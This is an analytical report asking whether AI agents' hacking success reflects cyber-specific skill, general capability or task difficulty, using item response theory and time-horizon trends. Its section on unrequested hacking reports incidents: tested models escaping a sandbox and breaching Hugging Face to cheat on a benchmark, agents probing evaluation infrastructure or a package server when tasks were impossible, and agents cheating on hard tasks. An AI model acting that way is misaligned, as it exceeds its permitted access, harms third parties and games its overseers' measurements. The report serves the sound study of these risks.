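# AI Hacking Success: Cyber-Specific Skill, General Ability or Task Difficulty?

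## What is being disputed

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, started out as programs that produce text. Developers now also run them as agents. An agent gets a goal and some tools, typically a command line. It issues a command, reads the output and issues the next command, sometimes for hours. Agents can write, repair and break into software this way, and AI companies and governments have built a growing set of tests to measure how well they break in.

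The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests whether AI agents can take over realistic simulations of a company's network. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol consistently compromised the whole network. The institute estimated that the same attacks would take human security experts several working days.

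This result shows at least that the models can take over that network, but people disagree about what more it shows. The models may have a skill particular to hacking, or they may write code well, reason well and keep going, and the network may have been easier for a machine than several days of expert labour would suggest. Both explanations fit the headline result, so other evidence is needed to settle the dispute.

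### Security terms and how tests keep score

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Getting from a vulnerability to an exploit can be hard. A tester may know that a certain file makes a program crash but have no idea how to turn the crash into control of the machine. The paper *ExploitGym* introduces a test of this step. Each task gives the agent an input that triggers a known vulnerability, and the agent must use the vulnerability to achieve a concrete result, such as reading a forbidden file or running its own code.

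A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. Zero-days matter as evidence because nobody has published them, so a model cannot recall them from its training data. They also matter to policy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, found that nearly every member treats discovering zero-day exploits as a major marker of danger.

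Most tests use either a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), which is a single security puzzle, or a cyber range, which is a simulated network of several machines. In a cyber range, the agent has to chain together many steps, such as getting in, finding passwords and moving to the next machine. Both kinds of test should run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching other systems.

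Scoring is usually automatic. In a CTF, the organisers hide a random string, the flag, where only a successful attacker should be able to read it. The agent submits a string, and a program compares it with the flag. A range can have several such checkpoints, so an agent that gets halfway earns partial credit. Automatic scoring makes it easy to repeat a test many times and compute a success rate. However, a simple program checks only the string, not how the agent got it, so an agent that finds the answer key gets the same mark as one that breaks the software, unless the designers add a further check. Getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, whether or not it involves breaking into a computer.

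A high score can also mean less than it appears to. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, complained in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that current tests cover only "the most bare bones fundamentals" and fall far short of showing what a model could do in a real environment. His company sells AI-driven security testing, so he has a commercial interest in this criticism. But the article describes a wider shift in testing from staged puzzles and already-fixed flaws to tasks such as gaining higher privileges on a machine or reaching a restricted network.

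### The rival explanations

One explanation for AI hacking success is that models have cyber-specific skill, meaning that they are better at hacking tasks than their ability at other tasks of equal difficulty would predict. A model that hacks very well but is just as good at programming and mathematics tasks of equal difficulty has no cyber-specific skill in this sense.

Cyber-specific skill would most obviously come from specialised training. WashU (2026) reported that Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis who works on safeguards for AI agents, was not surprised by the recent advances. The article points to fine-tuning, in which developers can train a general base model further on narrower material, in this case to find vulnerabilities.

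Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed one way of doing this, called Cyber-Zero. Training an agent normally requires a live environment where it can try commands and see what happens, but for many hacking challenges that environment is restricted or soon disappears. Contestants' write-ups of how they solved the challenges remain available. Cyber-Zero gives these to language models that play assigned roles and reconstruct how each session would have gone, command by command and response by response. The reconstructed sessions then serve as training material for another model. Specialised training for hacking therefore exists, but this doesn't show that Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol owe their results to it.

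A product name also does not show whether a model has cyber-specific skill. In April 2026, OpenAI gave vetted partners access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026) called a cyber-focused model. That could mean that OpenAI trained the model to hack better, or that it trained the model to refuse fewer security requests, which would not in itself improve the model's hacking skill.

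The rival explanation does without a separate hacking skill. On this view models have general capability, meaning ability shared across many kinds of task, and whether they succeed at a given piece of hacking depends on how that capability measures up to the task's difficulty. OpenAI's Fouad Matin gave a version of this view in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Asked what was pushing the risk up, he named "the model's ability to work for extended periods of time". That kind of persistence helps with nearly any long task. (Matin added that defenders would easily catch brute-force attacks that rely on it.)

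The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to link each threat they worry about to a test score. Its example of a cyber benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing reported problems in ordinary software and involves no hacking. Using it as a sign of hacking ability makes sense only if coding ability carries over to hacking.

Early users told Axios that the new models do familiar kinds of hacking faster and at greater scale, with no wholly new methods. This gives the general view some support, but less than it first appears to, because a specialist may be someone who does familiar things fast. The same users also said the models had become better at turning vulnerabilities into working exploits, which plausibly requires specialised knowledge.

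Much of the disagreement is about what "equal difficulty" means. Researchers often estimate a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. They then summarise a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours on programming tasks and twenty-four hours on hacking tasks. A defender of cyber-specific skill would cite the threefold gap as evidence. A critic would reply that expert hours are a poor measure of difficulty for a machine. Security work can involve reading enormous amounts of code and trying many variations, which is exhausting for people but fairly easy for a model. If so, twenty-four hours of hacking may be no harder for the model than eight hours of programming, and the apparent skill comes from mismeasuring difficulty. Distinguishing between these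 explanations requires a statistical model that treats ability and difficulty as separate quantities, and a measure of difficulty that does not come from the hacking scores.

Sudden jumps in hacking performance don't necessarily show a special skill either. Epoch AI combines tests of exploit development into a single cyber index, on which Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend. That trend is based on the hacking performance of previous models, so a jump in general capability at the same time would also have raised the two models' scores above it.

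There is also a mixed view, in which a model might need general capability to get anywhere at all, with specialised training adding to it. The size of the addition might differ between finding a flaw, exploiting it and crossing a network. This view fits *ExploitGym*, which describes exploitation as requiring low-level reasoning about programs (such as how a program lays out its data in memory), adaptation to what happens while the program runs, and sustained progress over long stretches of work. Knowledge of memory layout looks fairly specialised, but adaptation and persistence do not.

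Slater's account of Armadin loosely fits the mixed view. He told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of additional training and human expertise. That suggests specialised work can add a lot quickly, but it is unclear from his account how much came from the training and how much from the experts. Slater also regards the benchmarks as "useless". The mixed view is probably the easiest of the three to believe, but it is also the hardest to prove wrong. It is worth testing only if its supporters specify how much specialised training adds, and on which tasks.

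### Being able to hack, and hacking unasked

The dispute is about whether a model can hack. Why a model hacks when nobody asked it to is a separate question about propensity, which is how often a model does something in a given situation. Answering one question does not answer the other. For example, a professional tester whom companies pay to attack their networks is very capable of hacking but may rarely do it outside work.

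In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People then began to conflate whether a model could carry out such an attack with whether it would. Epoch AI argued in its newsletter that earlier tests had given good reason to expect models capable of this. It treated the fact that a model had actually carried out an attack, merely to cheat on a benchmark, as separate and very important.

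Tests of ability can mislead readers about propensity because of how companies set them up. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it disables certain safeguards during these evaluations so that the results reflect what a model can do. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but the results are much weaker evidence of how often a released product would hack, since OpenAI's released models run with safeguards and instructions that the tested models did not have.

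Task difficulty bears on the questions of both ability and propensity. For ability, a harder task means a lower success rate. For propensity, a harder task may raise the rate at which an agent abandons the assigned work and tries something else. In a simplified example, an agent cares only about its final mark. It has a chance *p* of succeeding by the intended route and a chance *q* of getting the mark some other way, such as by finding the answers on a server it has no permission to enter. The other way gives it a better chance whenever *q* is greater than *p*. Making the task harder lowers *p* and can leave *q* unchanged. If the task is impossible by the intended route, *p* is zero, and any other way with some chance of working is the better choice.

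The calculation also shows how ability affects propensity. A better hacker has a higher *q*, but a model with more general capability also has a higher *p* on the assigned task, so stronger models may not stray more often. The toy agent also has no disposition to respect limits, whereas developers try to train one into real agents.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty has this effect. Robert Wiblin quotes a finding by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Wiblin blames training, which in his view rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. However, hard tasks also tend to be long, which gives agents more chances to cheat, and not all cheating involves breaking into something.

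A competing explanation of unrequested hacking is that a model hacks because people have trained it to, told it to, or surrounded it with reminders of hacking. If the instructions or surroundings are the cause, the same model should hack less when the same problem is presented as ordinary office work. A habit acquired in training could persist even then.

The effect of a cybersecurity setting is hard to separate from the effect of the task's difficulty. Epoch AI describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity challenge. The model tried to get directly into the infrastructure that ran the evaluation and set off a security alert. The task was both impossible and framed as hacking, so either the difficulty or the framing could explain the model's behavior.

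In the other incident, during an OpenAI training run in May 2026, an agent received a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to files stored online, which the agent could not reach because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to get online by compromising the internal server that supplied its software packages, but failed. Nothing in a spreadsheet task suggests hacking, which counts against the idea that framing is always needed. But this is a single case, and it leaves open whether earlier training on security tasks had made this model inclined to try a break-in when stuck.

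### What turns on the answer

Forecasting is the most immediate practical issue. If hacking ability mostly follows general capability, then forecasts of general progress can also predict hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum relies on this assumption when it suggests using the amount of training computation as a first filter, then comparing the new model with a reference model to see whether its relevant general capability has changed materially. If hacking ability comes mostly from specialised training, a fairly small model could pass the filter and still be dangerous. The forum acknowledges that more training computation does not always mean more risk.

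The same uncertainty affects estimates of how soon dangerous abilities will spread. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's restrictions. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported estimates that one such model, GLM 5.2, had hacking ability between that of two Anthropic models released four to seven months before it. Epoch AI declined to assume that open-weight models would match Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol after the same delay, because those two models seemed to break the trend. Whether the same delay will apply to them depends partly on what caused the break.

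The answer also affects whether developers can remove hacking ability from a model. If hacking is a separate skill, a developer might be able to leave out the specialised training and still sell a good programming assistant. If it is mostly general capability applied to security problems, removing it would damage the coding and reasoning that customers pay for, and defenders would lose a tool for finding and repairing flaws. Developers would then have to rely on controlling who may use a model and for what, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with their most capable systems.

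The dispute about propensity affects where companies need safeguards. If cyber framing causes agents to hack without being asked, security tests need the strongest containment. If impossible tasks cause it, companies will also have to monitor agents doing routine work, such as filling in spreadsheets.

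## How skill and difficulty can be told apart in principle

When a class gets poor marks on an exam, the students may be weak or the questions may be hard, and the marks alone don't show which. Item response theory, a statistical approach to analysing test scores, gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends on how far the student's ability is above or below the question's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

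AI researchers now use item response theory on benchmarks, with models as the students. Counting how many models fail a task is a simpler way to measure its difficulty, but the count also depends on how capable those models are, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out. A task that half of a strong group fails may well be harder than one that every model in a weak group fails. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating all the abilities and difficulties together.

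The simplest version has one ability per model. To state the dispute about hacking, each model needs a second one that counts only on cyber tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ + δ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general ability, and δ is its extra cyber ability, which enters the formula only for cyber tasks. The task's difficulty is b, and its discrimination, a, is how fast the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. δ is large if models have cyber-specific skill and close to zero if general ability explains their success. In the second case, b is lower than expected wherever models do surprisingly well at hacking.

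### Why a high score fits both explanations

Suppose every model's δ and every cyber task's b both go up by one. The sum θ + δ − b doesn't change, so each model's predicted chance of success on each cyber task stays the same. Predictions for coding tasks don't change either, because they don't depend on δ. Skilled models facing hard tasks would therefore produce the same scores as less skilled models facing easier ones. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Many combinations of values fit the data equally well, however many models and tasks are tested, so choosing one requires an outside assumption.

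Suppose a is 1 and a model scores 50% on coding tasks and 73% on cyber tasks that take people equally long. The formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, measured in logits. A score of 50% is zero logits and 73% is about one, so the gap is about one logit. The scores fit equally well if the cyber tasks are as hard as the coding tasks and the model's δ is 1, if the model has no extra cyber ability and the cyber tasks are one unit easier, or if δ is 0.5 and the cyber tasks are half a unit easier.

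Educational testing has long dealt with a closely related problem. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews methods for finding questions that are easier for one group of people than for another group of equal ability. In its five-question example, the first three questions are equally hard for both groups, and the last two are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth question is equally hard for both groups, the second group's average ability appears 0.8 logits higher and the first three questions appear 0.8 logits harder for that group, but the predicted answers stay the same.

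The hacking dispute takes this form if the two groups are people and AI models. An analyst who assumes that coding tasks are equally hard for both will conclude that hacking tasks favour models. An analyst who instead assumes that hacking tasks are equally hard for both will conclude that models are more able than the first analyst thought and that coding tasks favour people. Wallin and Huang describe one solution, which is to assume that most questions favour neither group and choose the scale accordingly. That assumption may be reasonable for a carefully written exam, but it is much less reasonable for a comparison between people and AI models, because very different things are hard for each.

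### Comparing two models

Comparisons between models avoid some of this trouble. Suppose two models both score 50% on the coding tasks, but on the same set of cyber tasks one scores 50% and the other 73%. The difficulty of the cyber tasks, b, is unknown but the same for both models, so it cancels when one model's log-odds is subtracted from the other's. This leaves the difference between their δ values, which is about one logit. The second model therefore has more cyber ability than the first, relative to what their coding scores would predict.

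This is evidence that the two models differ in cyber-specific skill, but it doesn't show how much either one has. Both might have a great deal, or the weaker one might have none. If every leading developer trained its models equally hard on hacking, every δ could be large and comparing those models would not reveal it.

The argument also assumes that equal coding scores mean equal general ability, which may be false. If the coding tasks are short, the cyber tasks are long, and the second model is better at sustained work, it will do better on the cyber tasks because of a general ability that the coding tasks didn't measure. Wallin and Huang warn of the same problem in exams, where matching people on a measure that omits part of the ability in question can produce differences between groups that a fuller measure would remove. Researchers should therefore match models on several kinds of work,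 including long autonomous tasks. They also need enough tasks. With forty cyber tasks and one attempt at each, the gap between 50% and 73% is only a little over twice its standard error.

With many models, researchers can check whether one general ability accounts for most of the scores. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) did this with 29 models and 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. One general factor dominated, and a question's field explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers. The data made clearly separate abilities for each field unlikely but could not rule out weaker ones. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that ability in most subjects was close to general ability but differed substantially from it in a smaller group. These results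 make a small δ a sensible starting guess for a new field, but hacking may be one of the exceptions, and attacking a network is very different from answering an exam question.

### Human time as an anchor

Estimating δ itself, and not just differences in it, requires an outside measure of difficulty, usually human completion time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's time horizon as item response theory anchored to human time. In METR's version, each doubling of human time lowers a model's log-odds of success by a fixed amount. If that amount is half a logit, the one-logit gap in the example above equals two doublings, so the model's time horizon on cyber tasks is four times its horizon on coding tasks.

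Within a single field, the time humans take can rank tasks by difficulty quite well. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected forty professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and measured their difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve each one, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The models of 2024 succeeded in most attempts at challenges with times of up to eleven minutes. Without hints, they solved none with longer times. But the ranking would be the same if every hacking task were harder for models by the same amount, so it cannot show whether an eleven-minute hacking task is as hard for a model as an eleven-minute coding task.

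Even among software tasks, the same proportional increase in human completion time can mean a large or small increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using the data to estimate how difficulty rises with time. Difficulty for the models barely rose between two and thirty minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A fourfold gap between a model's cyber and coding horizons could reflect a large or small difference in ability, depending on how long those horizons are.

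Human time is a worse measure of difficulty between fields than within one. In a note for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the original time-horizon study reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, found that 44% of the tasks a skilled person finishes in under half an hour were still hard for agents. One could describe these results either as a skill the models lack or as tasks that are harder for machines than for people, which is the identification problem again. The UK AI Security Institute also uses expert time for its cyber tasks, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls such horizons "inexact predictors of performance".

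Completion time also depends on who is being timed, because security expertise is scarce and people differ enormously. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, cite an earlier study by RAND, a research institute, in which participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with the AI tools of 2025. The study therefore had almost no completion times to record for those challenges, though an elite team might have needed only an afternoon.

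The choice of people to time can create or hide a difference between fields. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to hacking and found a horizon about a tenth as long as METR's for software. Peters suspects that the human times explain much of this, because they were anchored to the first team to solve each challenge in competitions that attract the world's best teams, whereas METR timed ordinary professionals. If the elite teams are four times faster than ordinary professionals, and each doubling of time corresponds to half a logit, the choice of people alone shifts the comparison by a full logit. That shift is as large as the entire gap in the worked example and would hide a real cyber skill of that size.

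Most of Peters' other times were estimates made with AI help. As a software engineer with no background in offensive security, Peters relied more on the AI as the tasks got longer. Lyptus Research later used ten professional security experts in a similar study, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Ten experts are a clear improvement, but they cannot cover every speciality in the field.

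METR's own times have weaknesses too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original study, screened about 460 human attempts at one large group of tasks and kept 286 successful ones. Counting only the people who succeeded tends to make a hard task look shorter. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it timed knew less about each task than professionals know about their everyday work. These errors would matter less if they were equal in both fields, but nobody has shown that they are.

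METR's tasks are also an awkward baseline for judging cyber-specific skill because some of them involve hacking. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that many of the tasks lasting between one and four hours are security contests or machine-learning problems, and that METR's original data had only fourteen tasks of that length. If a developer trains a model on security contests, the model's horizon on METR's tasks rises too, though it is meant to measure general ability. Comparing that horizon with the model's cyber horizon would then understate its extra cyber skill.

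Knowledge causes a subtler problem, because human time doesn't show whether a model succeeded through skill or because the task was easy. Suppose a task takes an expert six hours, including four spent learning an unfamiliar file format. A model that learned the format in training can skip those four hours. If programmers of all kinds use the format, the knowledge is general and human time overstates the task's difficulty. If the format matters only in security work, the knowledge is part of δ.

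A memorised solution is worse because it raises the model's cyber score without raising its coding score, so the formula can't distinguish it from δ, even in a comparison between two models. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of the public challenges were in the models' training data, and also found models searching the web for published solutions. Zhang and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing recent competitions. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a stricter approach, in which the company keeps its hacking tasks private and designs them not to overlap with public ones.

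Other anchors are possible, though none is obviously better. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes having a language model rate what each task demands against written rubrics. This makes difficulty independent of both human speed and the tested models' scores, provided that the rubrics capture what makes hacking hard. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates difficulty from models' results and then converts it into human time. That could save the expense of timing people, but it doesn't help with this dispute, since any task that models usually solve will be rated easy. The bounties that companies pay for working exploits also look promising as an anchor, but the METR note mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success at them.

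### Hard targets and deep exploits

So far b has been a single number, but for hacking it combines at least two kinds of difficulty, which *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) treats as separate axes. One is how hardened the target is, from toy programs through ordinary open-source software to products with many layers of defence. The other is how far the exploit must go, from triggering the flaw or crashing the program to reading and writing its memory or running code of the attacker's choosing. A pass/fail test could count crashing a hardened browser and taking full control of a toy program as one success each, although they are very different achievements.

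*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) holds the target fixed and measures how far an agent gets in exploiting it. The target is V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with its normal defences switched on. Each task gives the agent a known flaw and the patch that fixed it. An automated grader checks each of 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running arbitrary code. For example, to test whether an agent can read any part of the target program's memory, the grader puts a random number at some address and asks the agent's exploit to fetch it.

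The results depend heavily on the step. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and caused a crash, but only GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code, and only on one flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time, did so on 18 of 41. In a later talk, Brumley gave higher figures for both models, 73% for Mythos and 68% for GPT-5.5, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. He also reported that each model triggered 39 of the 41 flaws.

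The measured difference in δ between two models can therefore be zero at one exploit depth and large at another. A tie at 39 out of 41 is weak evidence of equal skill, because tasks that nearly every attempt solves cannot separate strong models. When a test pools shallow and deep exploits, or toy and hardened targets, an apparent change in cyber skill may reflect only a change in the mix of tasks.

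### Where success is easy to check

Attackers can usually tell whether an attack worked, for example by checking whether a password opens the account. This could also explain high hacking scores, even if AI has no cyber-specific skill and the tasks aren't easy in general. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They are writing about AI research, but the same gap may exist within security.

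Checking helps in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and receives a reward when it succeeds, so developers need a reliable way to recognise success. Brumley argues that hacking suits this kind of training because a program can verify so many of its steps. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since he reports supplying some companies with up to 10,000 hacking environments a month. But if models do well because developers trained them on thousands of hacking environments, part of the result is cyber-specific skill, and easy checking only explains how developers could produce that skill with so little effort.

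Checking also helps while the model is working. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in fifty independent attempts about 92% of the time. It can therefore rely on repeated attempts if it can recognise a success. Otherwise, it ends up with fifty answers and no way to choose between them. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but there are ways to vary them. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes a simple script by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini that has a model search for flaws repeatedly, starting from a different source file each time. A second step asks the model to verify whether each reported flaw is exploitable.

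Hacking tasks and METR's software tasks are both scored automatically, so comparing them is a poor test of whether easy checking explains models' success at hacking. A better comparison is with security work that is hard to check, such as judging whether a new system's design is safe. If models were much worse at that than at breaking in, security knowledge would be an unlikely cause of their success. Easy checking alone would be a weaker explanation if models did well at both.

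### What each explanation predicts

Changing a model's training gives evidence that scores alone cannot. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026), which tests ways of suppressing dangerous abilities inside a model, reports that they removed less cyber ability than biology or chemistry ability, and gives overlap with general capability as one possible reason. If overlap is the reason, suppressing more cyber ability should also reduce the model's coding ability further. Specialised training aims to add cyber ability instead, but a gain in hacking after such training shows only that δ can rise.

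Matched tasks come closest to measuring δ itself. A researcher could take one faulty program and ask a model either to exploit the fault or to explain and repair it, choosing versions of the two tasks that require the same reasoning about the program. If the match is good, difficulty cancels within each pair, and the comparison would reveal even a cyber skill that every model shares. It is hard, however, to match the tasks without relying on how long humans take to do them.

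| Evidence | Cyber-specific skill | General capability, with hacking tasks easier for models than they look | Success that is easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores across models | Models with equal scores elsewhere differ on cyber tasks, unless all have similar extra skill | Cyber scores closely follow scores in other fields | Cyber scores follow scores on other checkable tasks more closely than scores on open-ended work |
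| Removal of cyber training data | Cyber scores fall much further than coding scores | Cyber scores fall little unless coding and reasoning suffer too | Cyber scores fall little if the model still trains on other checkable tasks |
| Specialised cyber training | Large gains on cyber tasks and little change elsewhere | Small gains, or gains that other fields share | Gains are largest with automatic rewards and carry over to other checkable tasks |
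| Matched tasks outside security | The model does better on the security version | The model does about equally well on both versions | The model does better on whichever version gives clearer feedback |

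## Comparing cyber scores with scores in other fields

If general capability explains hacking success, a model's hacking scores should be predictable from its scores in other fields. Most of the evidence compares how fast time horizons have grown in hacking and other fields. The rest comes from analyses that look for a common factor behind many benchmarks, and from a few models whose hacking scores have exceeded the trend.

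### How a time horizon is built

To find a model's time horizon in a field, a researcher runs the model on tasks of very different lengths, each with a human completion time, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

log-odds of success = s × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here t is the human time for a task, and s is how many logits the model loses each time t doubles. H is the 50% time horizon, because the log-odds are zero when t equals H. Some researchers prefer the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter. If s is half a logit, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. Researchers then plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates and work out how long the horizon takes to double.

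Errors in the human times affect the horizon much more than the doubling time. If the people timed were all twice as slow as real experts, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's software data. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

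Doubling times are therefore the safer way to compare fields, but they measure only how fast horizons grow. A shorter doubling time for hacking than for software would suggest that cyber-specific skill is growing. Equal doubling times would not rule out cyber-specific skill, because a constant amount of it would lengthen every model's cyber horizon by the same factor without changing the doubling time.

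### From six minutes to three hours

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a 2025 forum study by Peters, used 552 tasks from five datasets. CyBashBench (200 tasks) and NL2Bash (162) ask for short terminal commands. The rest are capture-the-flag challenges, with 100 beginner tasks from InterCode-CTF, 50 tasks from university competitions and all 40 from Cybench. Peters gave nine models one attempt at each task and fitted a trend to the seven that were state of the art when released. The task length horizon doubled about every five months and reached six minutes in mid-2025.

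The trend fits the horizons closely (R² = 0.94), but much of the data has little to do with hacking. Nearly two thirds of the tasks test terminal commands, and Peters assumed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would score zero on every capture-the-flag challenge. The early part of the trend therefore mostly shows how well older models wrote terminal commands.

The small model o4-mini surprisingly did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters thought this was probably noise, since each model had only one attempt per task. A forum commenter wasn't surprised, saying that o4-mini also beat or tied o3 on most science and mathematics benchmarks. If the commenter is right, o4-mini's hacking score was in line with its scores in other fields.

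In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) announced a larger study with Jack Payne. All the longer tasks in the first study had come from competitions, so the two planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real software vulnerabilities. They also planned to run each task several times and get time estimates from a paid security expert.

Lyptus Research's 2026 study used both of these additions along with the five original datasets. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research, the study covered fifteen models, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, and included a new set of 291 tasks. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months for frontier models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were above both trends, with horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

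Progress alone probably doesn't explain the increase from six minutes to three hours. The best models in the two studies came out about eight months apart, and at Peters' rate six minutes would have grown to about eighteen in that time. Progress may have sped up, but three hours is still ten times eighteen minutes, which suggests that the new tasks, human times and test conditions also made a large difference.

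The models' results depended heavily on how much computation they could use, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million to ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

The long-run doubling times, five months in Peters and 9.8 in Lyptus, differ mainly because of the oldest models. Extending Peters' trend back from six minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of well under a second, while Lyptus put it at 30 seconds. GPT-2 couldn't hack anything, so this difference is about how to score simple commands. The trends since 2024 are a better guide to hacking.

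### The UK AI Security Institute's estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the 80% horizon of models released since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

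Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, then far exceeded the trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and its test was close to the limit of what it could measure. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. When a model solves even the longest tasks, the fitted success curve never falls, so the time horizon depends on a guess about tasks that are not in the test.

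These results used a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit allows a fair comparison over time, but the published horizons therefore understate what the models can do.

### Beside the software trend

METR revised its software tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period, and 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, using the 80% horizon and models released since late 2024 to make the result comparable with its cyber estimate.

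| Estimate | Field | Models released | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Hacking | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, quoted by Clark | Hacking | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, quoted by Clark | Hacking | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
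| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2019 | 50% | 6.5 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2023 | 50% | 4.3 months |
| AISI, from METR's results | Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

In the closest comparisons, software horizons doubled slightly faster than hacking horizons. So up to February 2026, there is no sign that models gained hacking ability faster than programming ability. That counts against a fast-growing cyber-specific skill, but models could still have had one that stayed the same size.

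AISI's figures for hacking and software differ by half a month, and the choice of tasks could easily produce a difference that small. METR's revision alone cut its estimate for models since 2023 by more than a month, from 165.3 to 130.8 days. The choice of tasks could also be hiding a real difference in the other direction.

AI agents' speed relative to people varies widely across types of hacking task. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares human contestants with agents built on CAI, a system for running language models as hackers. The agents were 774 times faster than people at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, and 938 times faster at forensics. But they were slower than people at cryptography and at exploiting flaws in running programs. Speed isn't the same as success rate, but with ratios this far apart, a test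 suite with mostly reverse engineering tasks could give a much longer horizon than one with mostly cryptography tasks.

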